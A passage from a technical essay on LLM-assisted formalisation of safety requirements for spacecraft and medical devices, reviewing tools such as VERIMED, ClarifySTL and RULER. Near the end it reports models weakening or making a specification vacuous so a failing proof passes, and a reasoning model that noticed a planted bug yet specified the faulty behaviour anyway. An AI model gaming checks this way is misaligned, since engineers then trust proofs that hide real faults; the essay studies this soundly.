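The comparison isn't entirely even, because the direct request and NL2SPEC treated each requirement in isolation, without the interface tables. Part of the gap therefore comes from the tables rather than the method. Removing the dictionary reduced the number of correct formulas by 14, mostly because the model broke technical terms into meaningless pieces or picked a plausible but wrong variable.

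GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would very probably do better with a direct request because they would have less trouble assembling the logic. It is harder to see how a stronger model could work out from the sentence alone that deTCount stores a 12.8-second delay.

The nine wrong formulas are easy to miss because they are valid logic and look like the 67 correct ones. Some will fail against correct code, which will prompt an engineer to investigate. But a formula that is too permissive, such as one that uses ◇ ("eventually") where the requirement says "immediately", will usually pass, and the error can go unnoticed. Ma, Liang and colleagues also ran the 67 correct formulas through a verification tool, which confirmed 63 of them. They don't explain the other four results, but if a correct formula fails the check, the satellite's code may have a bug.

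### The angular-rate entry in the dictionary

One of the dictionary's examples seems to contain a reversed comparison. A requirement applies when the satellite has been turning at less than 0.15° per second on every axis for 44.8 continuous seconds. In the paper's text, the dictionary translates this as "dwCount > 44.8s", but in the figure illustrating the dictionary, the same phrase appears to become "dwCount <= 44.8s".

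For any value of dwCount, exactly one of these conditions is true. The requirement concerns leaving "rate damping", the mode in which the satellite stops itself tumbling. If dwCount records how long the satellite has been steady, the text is right, except perhaps at exactly 44.8 seconds. The figure's condition would be true from the moment the timer started and become false once the satellite had been steady for long enough.

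This may only be a mistake in drawing the figure, and it isn't evidence that the tool produced a wrong formula. But it shows how much the formulas depend on the dictionary. Experts supplied this kind of entry by hand, because the link between a turning rate and a counter isn't in the requirement. The model and the fixed rules would copy a reversed entry into every formula that used it. Correct code would violate such a formula, so engineers would probably find the error. But if an LLM had also written the code from the same dictionary, the code and the formula would agree, and the proof would succeed.

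The units could cause a similar problem. The software runs in cycles of 128 milliseconds, and 44.8 seconds is exactly 350 cycles. A variable with "Count" in its name might well hold the number of cycles, in which case "dwCount > 44.8" would become true after 45 cycles, or less than six seconds. Only the interface table or an engineer can confirm which unit the variable uses.

### Requirements that the tools could not resolve

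*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents Req2LTL, an earlier tool from an overlapping group, and tests it on 112 requirements collected from two spacecraft systems. Asked directly, GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the basic conditions that the formulas needed, but combined them correctly in only 49 cases. It had trouble with nested conditions and with words like "unless". Req2LTL has the model break each sentence down into a tree, layer by layer, and then uses fixed rules to produce the final formula. This raised the number of correct formulas to 99, or 88% (95% interval 81% to 93%), leaving 13 wrong.

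The other 13 were wrong, according to Ma, Wen and colleagues, because the requirements themselves were ambiguous or left out context. In one, a control system must start adjusting the heading "as soon as possible" after it receives a verified command, and ultimately bring the deviation below 2 degrees. The tool used ◇ for both parts, but the experts wanted the adjustment to start in the very next control cycle. The engineers who wrote "as soon as possible" presumably saw no need to be that specific, because everyone on the project knew how the control cycle worked.

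Engineers corrected all 13 wrong formulas within 10 minutes using a diagram of the tree, so a knowledgeable reader can fix such errors quickly. But they already knew which formulas were wrong. In a real project, someone would have to check all 112.

The 88% also doesn't cover requirements with an explicit time limit, such as a response within 5 seconds. Ma, Wen and colleagues excluded these because LTL has no clock. The infusion alarm needs such a limit. AeroReq2LTL can handle some of these requirements by comparing a timer variable with a number, but only if the software has such a variable and the dictionary identifies it.

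Neither experiment measures flow-down losses, because the experts' formulas came from the same document that the tool read.

### Tracing requirements across documents

Finding a lost requirement requires comparing two documents. *TraceLLM* (2026) describes this work, called traceability, as laborious and error-prone in large projects, and notes that older automatic methods suggest false links and miss real ones. Those methods mostly look for similar wording, so they can fail to connect a system engineer's "touchdown" with a programmer's "landing event".

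LLMs are better suited to this because they can recognise the same idea in different words. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that leading models did moderately to very well at linking a software project's goals to the tasks and chat discussions that carried them out. It also warns that a wrong link can mislead people who rely on it, for example to work out what a change will affect. The evidence on defective documents is thinner. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted defects in the requirements of five programs, none with more than 220 lines of code or 25 requirements. None of this work tests whether a model would notice a safety requirement that had dropped out between two levels.

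A requirement can also be linked without being fully covered. The lost Mars Polar Lander sentence was part of a numbered requirement that began with how often to read the sensors. The software requirements included the reading rate, so a table of links by number would have shown that requirement as covered. Test 27 had a link too. It is more useful to check, clause by clause, whether the lower document guarantees everything the upper one requires.

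Logic can make that question precise. If an LLM translates both levels of requirements into logic, a solver can look for behaviour that satisfies every software requirement but breaks a system requirement. For the lander, it would find a case where a sensor gives two positive readings at 1,500 metres and none afterwards, and the engine shuts down at 40 metres. The software requirements called for two consecutive positive readings from a good sensor but didn't restrict when those readings could occur. The solver is checking whether R follows from W and S, and a cheap translator could make this check routine.

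The translation would have to be good at both levels, and at AeroReq2LTL's accuracy many of the conflicts would come from translation errors. Other differences would be real but wouldn't matter, because a system document contains requirements for radar, engines and wiring that don't belong in the software requirements. The model needs information about which document should contain each clause.

Even a fairly accurate model would raise mostly false alarms, because real losses are rare. Suppose a system document has 1,000 clauses and five have been lost. A model that catches 90% of the losses and wrongly flags 5% of the other clauses would report four or five real losses and about 50 false ones. Using the model would still be worthwhile for a spacecraft, since an engineer can read 55 warnings in an afternoon.

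### What the documents did not contain

A model given the Cambrian project's requirements would probably have reported the missing software requirement. An engineer would then have closed the warning by pointing to the remaining requirement, which covers nearly the same ground. The model would not have reported the separate data path, because it would have found omissions by comparing the documents, and none of them mentioned that path.

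A model with more of the project's files might have done better. The hazard log showed that safety depended on the display, the standard required designers to look for single points of failure, and the code showed which thread fed the display. Few people read all three. A model can read them all, and for every safety check in the system it could identify which parts of the program the check shares with the thing it checks. It would need the code to do this, because so little of the original design record survived that Hitachi had to reverse-engineer its own product to explain the failure to RAIB.

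Some of the relevant information was outside the files that the Cambrian team controlled. The French redesign belonged to another customer's project and came after the assessor had closed its query. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all methods for recovering links, including LLM-based ones, work retrospectively. Authors can do more by recording links as they write. If the Cambrian safety report had listed the exact French version it relied on, a change to that version could have triggered a review automatically, although Ansaldo STS might still have answered that the signallers' check was enough.

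Researchers could test much of this fairly easily by taking a finished project with two levels of documents, removing single clauses from the lower level, weakening others, and leaving most of it unchanged. Deletion is realistic for flow-down losses because someone had already thought of the lost requirement. For the same reason, it was too easy a test for missing requirements. Some of the deleted clauses should come from the middle of a longer requirement, as the lost clause did on Mars Polar Lander. Researchers should count false alarms on the unchanged clauses as well as the losses found, and should separately score clauses whose meaning depends on a table.

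## Ambiguous and contradictory requirements

Ambiguous and contradictory requirements can be found within a single document, while finding a flow-down loss requires comparing two. Translating a sentence into logic forces the translator to choose one meaning, and a solver can then check whether the formulas conflict. Formalization therefore suits these errors better than any others in the record, and engineers used it to find them decades before LLMs could write formulas.

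### What engineers found by hand

Much of the evidence comes from flight guidance systems made by Rockwell, an American avionics company that later became Rockwell Collins. These systems calculate how an aircraft should pitch and roll to follow the pilot's chosen course. Their "mode logic" determines which mode is active, such as holding a heading or following a navigation signal.

Naydich and Nowakowski (1998), in *Flight Guidance System Validation using SPIN*, translated Rockwell's specification of this logic for a model checker. The specification had about 30 inputs, some with thousands of possible values, and about 60 internal variables. That was too much for a complete search, but a partial one found typing errors, mode changes that could never occur, and violations of conditions that should always hold. Some of the specification's notation had no precise meaning, so they had to choose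 one before they could run any checks.

Around the same time, Rockwell's engineers entered a flight guidance specification into SCR*, a set of tools for checking requirements, and found 28 errors, many of them serious. They found about a third while entering the specification, a third by running the consistency checker, and a third in simulation. NASA researchers ran the same consistency checker on software requirements for the International Space Station and also found several errors.

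Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl (2003), in *Proving the Shalls*, translated all 281 English requirements for a flight guidance system's mode logic into temporal logic. They wrote a separate 160-page model of how the system should behave, and a model checker tested it against the requirements in under an hour. One requirement, that pressing the heading switch must select heading mode, failed in two situations. The half of the system acting as a backup did not respond to the switch, which the engineers already knew, and another event arriving at the same moment could override the press.

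The second failure was one of a class of errors involving simultaneous inputs, some of which put the model into an unsafe state. On the active side, any subset of the 21 relevant inputs could change in the same step, giving about two million combinations, far too many for a person to consider. The team solved this by ranking the events and, in most cases, acting only on the highest-ranking one. Contradictions between requirements often take this form. For example, "switch A selects mode A" and "switch B selects mode B" conflict only when both switches are activated at once.

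Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* gives larger counts. In an early version of the mode logic for a business-jet flight control system, formal verification found 26 errors, 17 of them with the model checker. Rockwell's engineers judged that testing and inspection could have missed 13 of those 17 and probably would have missed another. In software that determines what the cockpit displays show, checking 563 properties led to 98 corrections. Miller doesn't sort these errors by type, so some may be plain design mistakes.

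The clearest case of ambiguity comes from a Rockwell processor called the AAMP5. While writing its formal specification, the team found ambiguities in the informal one. Raising these with the developers was enough to expose two errors in the microcode, the low-level program that carries out each instruction. Writing the specification found more real errors than the later proofs, which caught only two errors that the developers had planted as a test. It was also slow, taking 1,155 hours for 108 instructions, or about 11 hours each.

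### Four questions for a solver

Hall and Eiers built VERIMED, a tool that uses an LLM to write formal specifications. They tested it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood by passing it alongside a special fluid in a filter called the dialyzer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated all 64 requirements into formulas in a single request. It had to use a fixed list of 85 variables, so that every formula used the same name for the same thing.

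Of the 64 requirements, 39 have the form p → q, where p is a condition and q is the required response. The other 25 must always hold. C stands for background facts, such as that a flow rate can't be negative, and M stands for C together with all 64 requirements. The solver runs four checks, each of which searches for a state of the machine:

| Check | The solver searches for a state that satisfies | Meaning if no such state exists | Result |
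|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M | The requirements contradict one another | Consistent |
| Vacuity | C ∧ p | The condition can never occur | None of the 39 vacuous |
| Violatability | C ∧ p ∧ ¬q | The background facts already guarantee the requirement | All 64 violatable |
| Redundancy | (M without this requirement) ∧ p ∧ ¬q | The other requirements already guarantee it | 2 of 64 redundant |

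(The symbol ¬ means "not". For a requirement without a condition, the last two checks use the negation of the whole requirement in place of p ∧ ¬q.)

The consistency check can miss contradictions because it requires only one state that satisfies everything. Two of the 64 requirements set the volume of air in the blood that the machine must detect. The limit is 0.2 mL when the flow is "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL when it is "200 to 400 mL/min". If both ranges include 200, the limit at that flow must be both 0.2 mL and 0.3 mL. M is still consistent, because the solver can choose a flow of 100 mL/min.

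Hall and Eiers's experiment confirms this weakness. They rewrote each of the 64 requirements to contain a plausible fault, and all 64 faulty sets were consistent. In one, when the fluid was too cold, the machine had to do the opposite of disconnecting and sounding an alarm. Any state in which the fluid is not too cold satisfies this requirement.

A stricter check would take the conditions two at a time and look for a state where both hold and the machine meets every requirement. The 39 conditions form 741 pairs, which is little work for a solver. This check would report the conflict at 200 mL/min. It could also find some of Rockwell's clashes between simultaneous events, if the formulas represented those events.

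### Two alarms that looked redundant

The redundancy check flagged two of the machine's protections. One requirement sends the fluid around the dialyzer, away from the patient's blood, whenever the fluid's conductivity goes outside permissible limits. (Conductivity indicates how much salt the fluid contains.) Another requires the conductivity to be between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. When VERIMED checks the first requirement, it assumes the second holds in every state. The conductivity is then never out of range, so the solver classifies the bypass as redundant.

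In the second case, the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if venous pressure, measured where blood returns to the patient, falls below a lower limit. Another requirement is that the pressure stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit at all times. This would mean the pressure can never fall below the limit, but in a hospital it can, for example if the needle comes out.

Hall and Eiers treat such a flag as a reason for an engineer to investigate, not as a final judgment. An engineer who simply deleted both requirements would remove the protection in the situations that call for it. The designers want the conductivity to stay in range, which makes it a requirement, but the formula wrongly states it as a fact about the world. Alarms exist for the times when something else has failed, so a check based on the assumption that nothing else has failed will tend to flag them as unnecessary.

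It would help to have the solver also search for a state that satisfies the condition p and all the other requirements. If it finds none, another requirement has ruled out p, which is suspicious if the flagged requirement is for an alarm. If it finds one, another requirement already specifies the same response, and the flagged requirement may be a duplicate.

The misplaced fact also affects VERIMED's answers to questions about what the machine must do in a given situation. VERIMED adds the situation to M and accepts an LLM's answer if no state that satisfies both makes the answer false. On 65 such questions, the solver accepted 55.4% of answers when the LLM got no feedback, 80.0% when VERIMED listed the violated requirements, and 98.5% when it also supplied a counterexample. But a conductivity of 17 mS/cm contradicts M, so for a question about that situation, no state satisfies both and the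 solver would accept any answer, including "do nothing".

The fluid's temperature has a similar pair of requirements, a permitted range and a bypass outside it, but the check didn't flag that bypass. The LLM must have encoded the two pairs differently, probably because both ranges apply to a "parameter", which could mean either the value that staff set or the value that the machine measures. If temperature has a separate variable for each, the measured value can be out of range even when the set value is within it, so the bypass still has a purpose.

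### Five translations of a temperature range

To look for ambiguity, VERIMED has the LLM translate each requirement five times with the randomness turned up. Two translations a and b agree if neither permits anything the other forbids, that is, if the solver finds no state that satisfies either C ∧ a ∧ ¬b or C ∧ b ∧ ¬a.

Hall and Eiers illustrate this with the requirement that the fluid's temperature be within 33 to 40°C. Three readings differ only at the ends of the range:

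| Temperature | 33 < T < 40 | 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 | 33 < T ≤ 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33°C | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 36°C | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 40°C | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

No temperature satisfies the first reading but not the second. However, the solver finds that 33°C satisfies the second but not the first, so the two readings aren't equivalent. The LLM then uses that temperature to rewrite the sentence, and VERIMED translates the new version another five times. In the experiment, this requirement produced two distinct formulas, and adding "inclusive" reduced them to one. Anyone who knows the machine can say whether 33°C is acceptable, even if they can't read the formulas.

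VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements as ambiguous, or 19% (95% interval 11% to 30%). The true number may be lower. Five translations can produce at most five distinct formulas if each counts as one formula, but one flagged requirement reportedly produced 14 and two others produced six each. Most likely, the program compared separate pieces of the translations. If one translation had a formula for "activate bypass" and another for "disconnect the dialyzer", those two formulas would then look like a disagreement. One flagged sentence also appears to have only one reading, and its rewrite does little more than replace "put the machine in bypass" with "activate bypass mode".

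After rewriting, all 12 requirements produced a single formula. A rewrite can also achieve this by changing what the requirement asks for, and at least two seem to have done so:

- The original has a pump deliver anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewrite mentions only the rate.
- The original limits the volume pumped backwards to 400 mL, in a sentence of its own that arguably applies at all times. The rewrite applies the limit only during the initiation phase, when fluid removal is on and the machine has detected backward rotation. If the detection fails, so does the limit.

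Both are flow-down losses introduced by a tool for improving requirements. VERIMED shows the user the final wording, and the user could notice the change by comparing it with the original.

### When all the translations agree

Agreement between five translations is weaker evidence than disagreement. The conductivity range has the same form as the temperature range and is ambiguous in the same way at its endpoints, but VERIMED flagged only the temperature. Chance could explain this. If each translation has a 10% chance of using the less common of two readings, all five will agree 59% of the time. With 20 translations, this falls to 12%. More translations don't help if the model uses the same reading every time.

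*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, August 2026) shows that models can make the same mistake this consistently. Newcomb and Ochoa had six LLMs translate each of 15 requirements from published software documents five times, then judged all 450 formulas by hand. About three-quarters were correct, with individual models ranging from 63% to 83%.

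One of the hardest requirements allows operators to override an automatic mode manually, except during EMCON and HERO conditions. (EMCON restricts radio transmissions, and HERO concerns the danger that they pose to explosives.) Leaving out a detail about timing, a typical wrong translation was

□(automatic ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO → override_permitted)

During EMCON, the condition to the left of the arrow is false, so the formula is satisfied whether or not the software permits an override. Software that always permits an override would pass, because the translation has lost the exception that the sentence was written to state.

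Only five of the 30 translations of this requirement were correct, and four of the six models got it wrong on all five attempts. If a model's five wrong formulas are equivalent, VERIMED's test would find no ambiguity and let the requirement through. Pooling the translations from all six models would have revealed a disagreement between the five correct ones and the rest. A team that samples from only one model can miss such disagreements.

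The models also did badly on a requirement that the person who started a call may talk while others may only listen. Many formulas covered the talker or the listeners but not both, and just eight of 30 were right. Across the whole experiment, Newcomb and Ochoa recorded 32 errors in which a formula left out part of the requirement and 23 in which it could be true even when the requirement was violated. Either kind of error can produce a weak specification.

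They also conclude that consistency is unrelated to performance, since GPT 5.2 was both the most accurate model and the least consistent. This is weak evidence about VERIMED, because they counted two formulas as the same only if their structure matched. GPT 5.2 sometimes wrote equivalent formulas in different ways, which a solver-based check would count as agreement. Newer models probably translate more accurately than these six, but five samples from one model will still share that model's tendencies.

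### Round trips and planted faults

Hall and Eiers also test whether translations are faithful by having an LLM turn each formula back into English and then turn that English into a new formula, which the solver compares with the first. All 64 hemodialysis requirements passed. Of the 144 requirements for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, 135 (94%) passed immediately and the other nine passed after one repair.

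But the round trip starts with a formula that may already be wrong. Suppose the LLM translates "exceeds 400 mL" as volume ≥ 400. That formula becomes "is 400 mL or more" in English, which translates back to volume ≥ 400. The two formulas match, but both are wrong. VERIMED also measures how similar the new English is to the original, but the score reflects general resemblance and probably wouldn't change much if the only difference is whether exactly 400 mL counts.

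The nine mismatches may be more informative than the 135 matches. They included dropped "else" branches, mixed-up alarm codes and missing constraints from tables. These errors arose while the LLM was working from its own formulas and English. The first translation had to handle the same kinds of content in the original document, but with no earlier formula to compare against, which could have revealed a mistake.

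In another experiment, Hall and Eiers made 256 altered requirements, four from each original, based on kinds of fault in FDA reports about dialysis machines. VERIMED detected 249 of them (97%). In the experiment with 64 rewritten requirements, it detected 63. "Detected" here means that the solver could distinguish the altered formula from the original. This is good evidence that translation preserves small changes in meaning. It doesn't show that VERIMED would find a wrong threshold in a real project, where there may be no correct version to compare it with.

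Comparing the old and new versions of a requirement would be useful for checking revisions, since a project already has the previous version, and changes after release caused most of the software recalls in the FDA's older figures. Whenever someone edits a requirement, a solver could produce an example of a situation that one version allows and the other forbids. The engineer could then decide whether the change was intended.

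### Asking the user

VERIMED lets an LLM choose the new wording and shows it to a person afterwards. For a flow of exactly 200 mL/min, the LLM chose the stricter air limit of 0.2 mL. That choice is sensible, but someone who knows what the machine and the patient need should make it.

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has an LLM ask clarifying questions before producing the final formula. The tool separates vagueness, where a detail such as a number or deadline is missing, from ambiguity, where a sentence has several distinct meanings. It asks about vague details until it detects no more, then looks for ambiguity. When it finds some, an LLM writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and compares the translations with the original to work out what to ask. The final formula is in signal temporal logic, which can express numerical values and time limits,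 such as how soon an alarm must sound.

The tool's detectors were right 90.9% of the time on average, and in a human evaluation it clarified 93.8% of defective requirements. Fang and colleagues also report that the formulas were about 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate than those of the best previous method on two benchmarks.

Their main example shows that a good answer can still get lost. If a signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, another signal x₂ must decrease for the next 30 seconds. The tool asks how much x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user says that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The resulting formula is

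F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

F means "at some time in this interval" and G means "throughout this interval". Both intervals count from the same starting point. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the user wants x₂ to decrease between 100 and 130 seconds, but the formula constrains it between 0 and 30 seconds. The formula also requires x₂ to be below 0.5, while the user wants it to decrease by 0.5. These may just be slips in an illustration. In a real project, someone could catch such errors by having a program generate a few signals that the formula allows and showing them to the user, in addition to asking the user about the English wording.

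### The argument for cheap formalization

There is a strong argument that LLMs will remove many errors of this type. Whenever Rockwell's engineers formalized a specification, they found mistakes in it, even though experienced people had written it carefully. Few projects had the resources to do the same. If a machine can translate 64 requirements in one request, a team can check the whole document and repeat the check after every edit. Engineers may be willing to do this. Miller reports that once Rockwell had automated the translation of its display software's design for the model checker, the developers wrote their own properties and checked them after every design change.

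These errors are also easier to find than the others in the record. Comparing the two sentences is enough to show that "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" overlap, but discovering that the landing-gear assumption behind the Warsaw overrun was false required knowing how much weight a fast-moving A320 puts on its wheels. Unclear boundaries, overlapping ranges and directly contradictory rules will therefore probably become rare on projects that run such checks.

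Easy translation with an LLM doesn't automatically bring the benefits of formalizing by hand. On the AAMP5, the people writing the formal specification found the errors because they couldn't tell what the informal one meant and raised the problem with the developers. An LLM instructed to output only formulas will choose one reading without raising the problem. The formula may then hide the ambiguity from programmers, who might have asked about an unclear sentence but can't tell from a precise formula that another reading was possible. Repeated translation and clarifying questions are attempts to get someone to notice the ambiguity.

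Rockwell also had two descriptions of the flight guidance system, the 281 requirements and the behavioural model, and many errors appeared as disagreements between them. VERIMED works from one text and can't detect a requirement that the text omits. All its output also depends on its list of variables, and Hall and Eiers leave building such lists automatically to future work. If a list has a single variable for both set and measured conductivity, all five translations will treat them as the same quantity, and further sampling can't reveal the error.

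VERIMED also handles time poorly, because its formulas describe one state at a time. It can only approximate a requirement that a pump stop and stay stopped, and it can't represent the order in which two events arrive. Model checkers routinely handle such requirements, so this is a limitation of the tool more than of the approach. Document length may be a harder problem, since Hall and Eiers note that industrial documents for medical software are often ten times longer than theirs.

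A project's change history could provide a better test than planted faults. Teams often reword a requirement after a tester or programmer misreads it. Researchers could give a tool the earlier wording of these requirements, mixed with requirements that nobody ever questioned, and see which ones it flags. They could then check whether the tool's preferred reading matches the one the team eventually chose. VERIMED's convergence figures and round trips can't show whether the two match.

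## Specifications that copy errors from the code

A model that sees only an English requirement can misread it, but only a model that also sees the program can copy the programmer's mistakes. This is how the infusion pump's mistyped limit, 4000 instead of 400, ended up in a misled specification. A weak specification would have let the same fault through without copying it, for instance by requiring only that the alarm output be either on or off.

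A verifier usually can't prove much about a loop without a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Writing one requires knowing how the loop works, so a model still needs to see the program. A function's precondition and postcondition should come from the requirement, and its invariants and other proof aids from the code. A model that writes all of them at once can easily take the postcondition from the code too.

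### An experiment with 903 faulty programs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often specifications copy errors from the code. They converted contestants' solutions to 500 programming-contest problems into 1,403 C programs. Of these, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers because of real human mistakes. They gave three models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro) each problem's description together with a program, and had them write a specification in ACSL, the annotation language of the C verifier Frama-C. They didn't tell the models when a program was wrong.

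If a program is faulty, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. But a proof can also fail because the specification is nonsense or because the prover runs out of time. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each faulty program on up to 40 contest tests, starting with tests that it fails, and compiled the specification into checks that stop the program when it violates one. They then combined the two results:

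| Label | Proof | Behaviour of the checks on the test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fails | Accept fewer than 60% of the runs with a wrong answer |
| Wrong | Fails | Accept at least 60% of the runs with a wrong answer |
| Weak | Succeeds | Accept at least 60% of the wrong runs and stop at most 10% of the right ones |
| Misled | Succeeds | Accept fewer of the wrong runs, or stop more of the right ones |

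The label "other" covers specifications that the checks couldn't handle, mostly because too few tests would run or too many timed out.

These rules are rough, since a specification that stops every run, right or wrong, can count as correct. The line between weak and misled is also odd. A successful proof means that the program obeys the specification on every input the precondition allows, so a specification that copies the fault exactly should accept every wrong run and then count as weak in the table. Once a program has passed its proof, the checks should stop it only in special cases, such as when an input violates the precondition.

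People also labelled 50 specifications for each model, which gives a check on the rules. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, came to between 0.51 and 0.57. Without the "other" cases it was between 0.67 and 0.72. The full results for the 903 faulty programs use the automatic labels:

| Model | Valid ACSL | Correct | Faulty programs that passed | Misled | Weak |
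|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 83 (16.9% of valid) | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 69 (13.5%) | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 33 (4.5%) | 27 | 6 |

For every model, about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that the automatic rules count as correct. For GPT-5.5, that figure is probably too low. It tends to write elaborate specifications with auxiliary definitions, and the rules classified 303 of them as "other". In its human-labelled sample, 25 specifications were neither weak nor misled. People judged 15 of those 25 faithful, but the rules found only seven. If the share that people judged faithful held for all 694 of GPT-5.5's failed proofs, about 46% of the faulty programs would have a faithful specification (95% interval 31% to 59%). The same calculation gives about a quarter for the other two models.

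GPT-5.5 also let far fewer faulty programs through, but the improvement was uneven. Compared with GPT-5.4-mini, the share of valid specifications that were weak fell from 7.1% to 0.8%, while the share that were misled fell only from 9.8% to 3.7%. As a result, 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 false acceptances were misled (82%, interval 66% to 91%). Given the odd rule, the human labels are a safer guide to this split, and they show the same pattern. Of the 25 specifications in each model's sample that people labelled weak or misled, 14 were misled for GPT-5.4-mini, 15 for DeepSeek and 19 for GPT-5.5. This would make sense if better models mainly write more precise specifications, because added precision can fix a weak specification but not one that describes the wrong behaviour.

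### What a successful proof is worth

A false acceptance rate of 4.5% sounds reassuring until one looks at the correct programs, which rarely passed either. Someone who has just seen a proof succeed wants to know how likely the program is to be faulty. The answer depends on both pass rates and on how many programs were faulty to begin with. The last column assumes that half were:

| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed | Faulty share of passing programs |
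|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 (14.6%) | 83 of 903 (9.2%) | 39% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 (15.6%) | 69 of 903 (7.6%) | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 (25.2%) | 33 of 903 (3.7%) | 13% |

If only one program in ten were faulty, the figure for GPT-5.5 would drop to under 2%.

The same model did better without formal logic. Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, a method in which an LLM tracks the program's state in English and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. On a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones this way and 6.4% of the faulty ones. If half the programs were correct, 7% of those it accepted would be faulty, compared with 13% of those accepted by proof. The proofs were less reliable because they depended on specifications that nobody had checked.

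Some faulty programs may also have been rejected only because the prover was weak. None of GPT-5.5's 207 valid specifications for faulty programs with nested loops passed, but only five of the 172 correct programs with nested loops did. Across all faulty programs, GPT-5.5 wrote 156 specifications labelled "wrong", which accept most wrong answers and were harmless only because the proof failed. Frama-C ran with two automatic solvers and a 30-second limit. The agents that now write long proofs would prove more, and some of those 156 specifications would probably pass. Better proving could therefore raise the rate of false acceptance unless the specifications also improve.

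### The rhombus problem

One of the contest problems shows why the code is a tempting source for a specification. A first-order rhombus is a single cell, and each higher order adds every cell that shares a side with the previous shape. The program must return the number of cells in a rhombus of order n. A correct solution just returns 2n(n − 1) + 1, which gives 1, 5, 13 and so on.

When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a postcondition that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1. Frama-C proved it at once, since the two sides are the same expression. When GPT-5.5 also saw the description, it followed the definition instead:

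count(1) = 1, and count(n) = count(n − 1) + 4(n − 1)

This is arguably the better specification, because a reader can compare it with the problem. But the proof now needs induction. If the formula holds for n − 1, the count for n is 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1), which simplifies to 2n(n − 1) + 1. This proof is easy by hand, but Frama-C's automatic provers couldn't find it, so the specification failed on a correct program.

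If the programmer had typed a plus instead of the minus and returned 2n(n + 1) + 1, a postcondition copied from the code would contain the same error, and the proof would be just as easy. The recursive version would expose the error at n = 1, where the program returns 5 although there is only one cell.

Across the 500 correct programs and three models, specifications passed in 22.7% of cases when the model saw only the code, 18.5% when it saw the code and the description, and 9.3% when it saw only the description and the function's inputs and output type. Anyone who ranks methods by how often the proof succeeds will conclude that describing the requirement to the model makes its specifications worse.

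### Repairing a failed proof

Many tools send the verifier's error message back to the model and ask it to try again. This is sensible when the program is correct, because the failure usually means that an invariant is missing or the specification is wrong. But if the program is faulty, the failure may be the correct result, and the tool still asks the model to fix it.

Suppose the pump's code contains the mistyped 4000, but its specification correctly requires the alarm to sound above 400 mL. The verifier reports that the alarm is off at 1,000 mL. A model that may edit only the specification can remove this error in three ways, all of which the prover accepts. It can raise the limit to 4,000, which gives a misled specification; delete the formula, which gives a weak one; or add the precondition that the volume never exceeds 400 mL, which makes the requirement vacuous. The useful response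 is to stop and report a fault in the program, but a loop that ends only when the proof succeeds does not allow this.

Wang and colleagues built a workflow, RULER, that does have one. The model first works out the precondition and postcondition from the description alone. It then sees the code and writes the full specification, and an LLM judge can end the repairs even if the proof still fails, provided the specification looks faithful. "Success" in the results means a passing proof for a correct program and the label "correct" for a faulty one:

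| Method | Correct programs, three models | Faulty programs, three models | Faulty programs, GPT-5.5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 277 of 1,500 | 676 of 2,709 | 235 of 903 |
| Two stages | 248 | 680 | 256 |
| Two stages and repair | 364 | 799 | 251 |

Repair helped overall, and it helped more on correct programs (from 18.5% to 24.3%) than on faulty ones (from 25.0% to 29.5%). On faulty programs, GPT-5.5 wrote 256 correct specifications without repair and 251 with it. That drop could easily be chance, since each configuration seems to have run once, but the number didn't rise even though repair gave GPT-5.5 119 more specifications with valid syntax. Its share of correct specifications peaked after the first round of repair and then fell, which is consistent with further rounds pulling a good specification towards the code.

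One way to keep a specification from copying the code's errors is to write it without the code. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) describes a tool called CG² that repairs contracts by comparing them with the original task, without using any implementation or test run. The contracts then guide a model that writes the code, so there is no faulty program to copy when the contracts are repaired. This approach doesn't help a team whose program already exists.

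### Bugs that a model notices and specifies anyway

Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode to keep the answers short. Reasoning first might have helped the models spot the fault, but an older experiment suggests that spotting a fault isn't enough to avoid copying it.

Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, planted subtle bugs in 50 small C programs and had DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, write three specifications for each without telling it what the programs were for. When the original function names were left in place, the model mentioned the bug in its written reasoning in 110 of 150 attempts. One palindrome test compared the first letter with the invisible marker at the end of the text instead of with the last letter. The model worked this out, then wrote that "we have to annotate it as is" and specified the faulty behaviour.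 All the reasoning that Granberry and colleagues examined contained a similar statement.

They then changed the prompt to say that the code might have bugs and to ask for the intended behaviour. The specifications shifted towards that behaviour, though the paper doesn't give a count. *Specify What?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, found that GPT-4's specifications for buggy programs followed the intention without such a prompt, so the default seems to vary between models.

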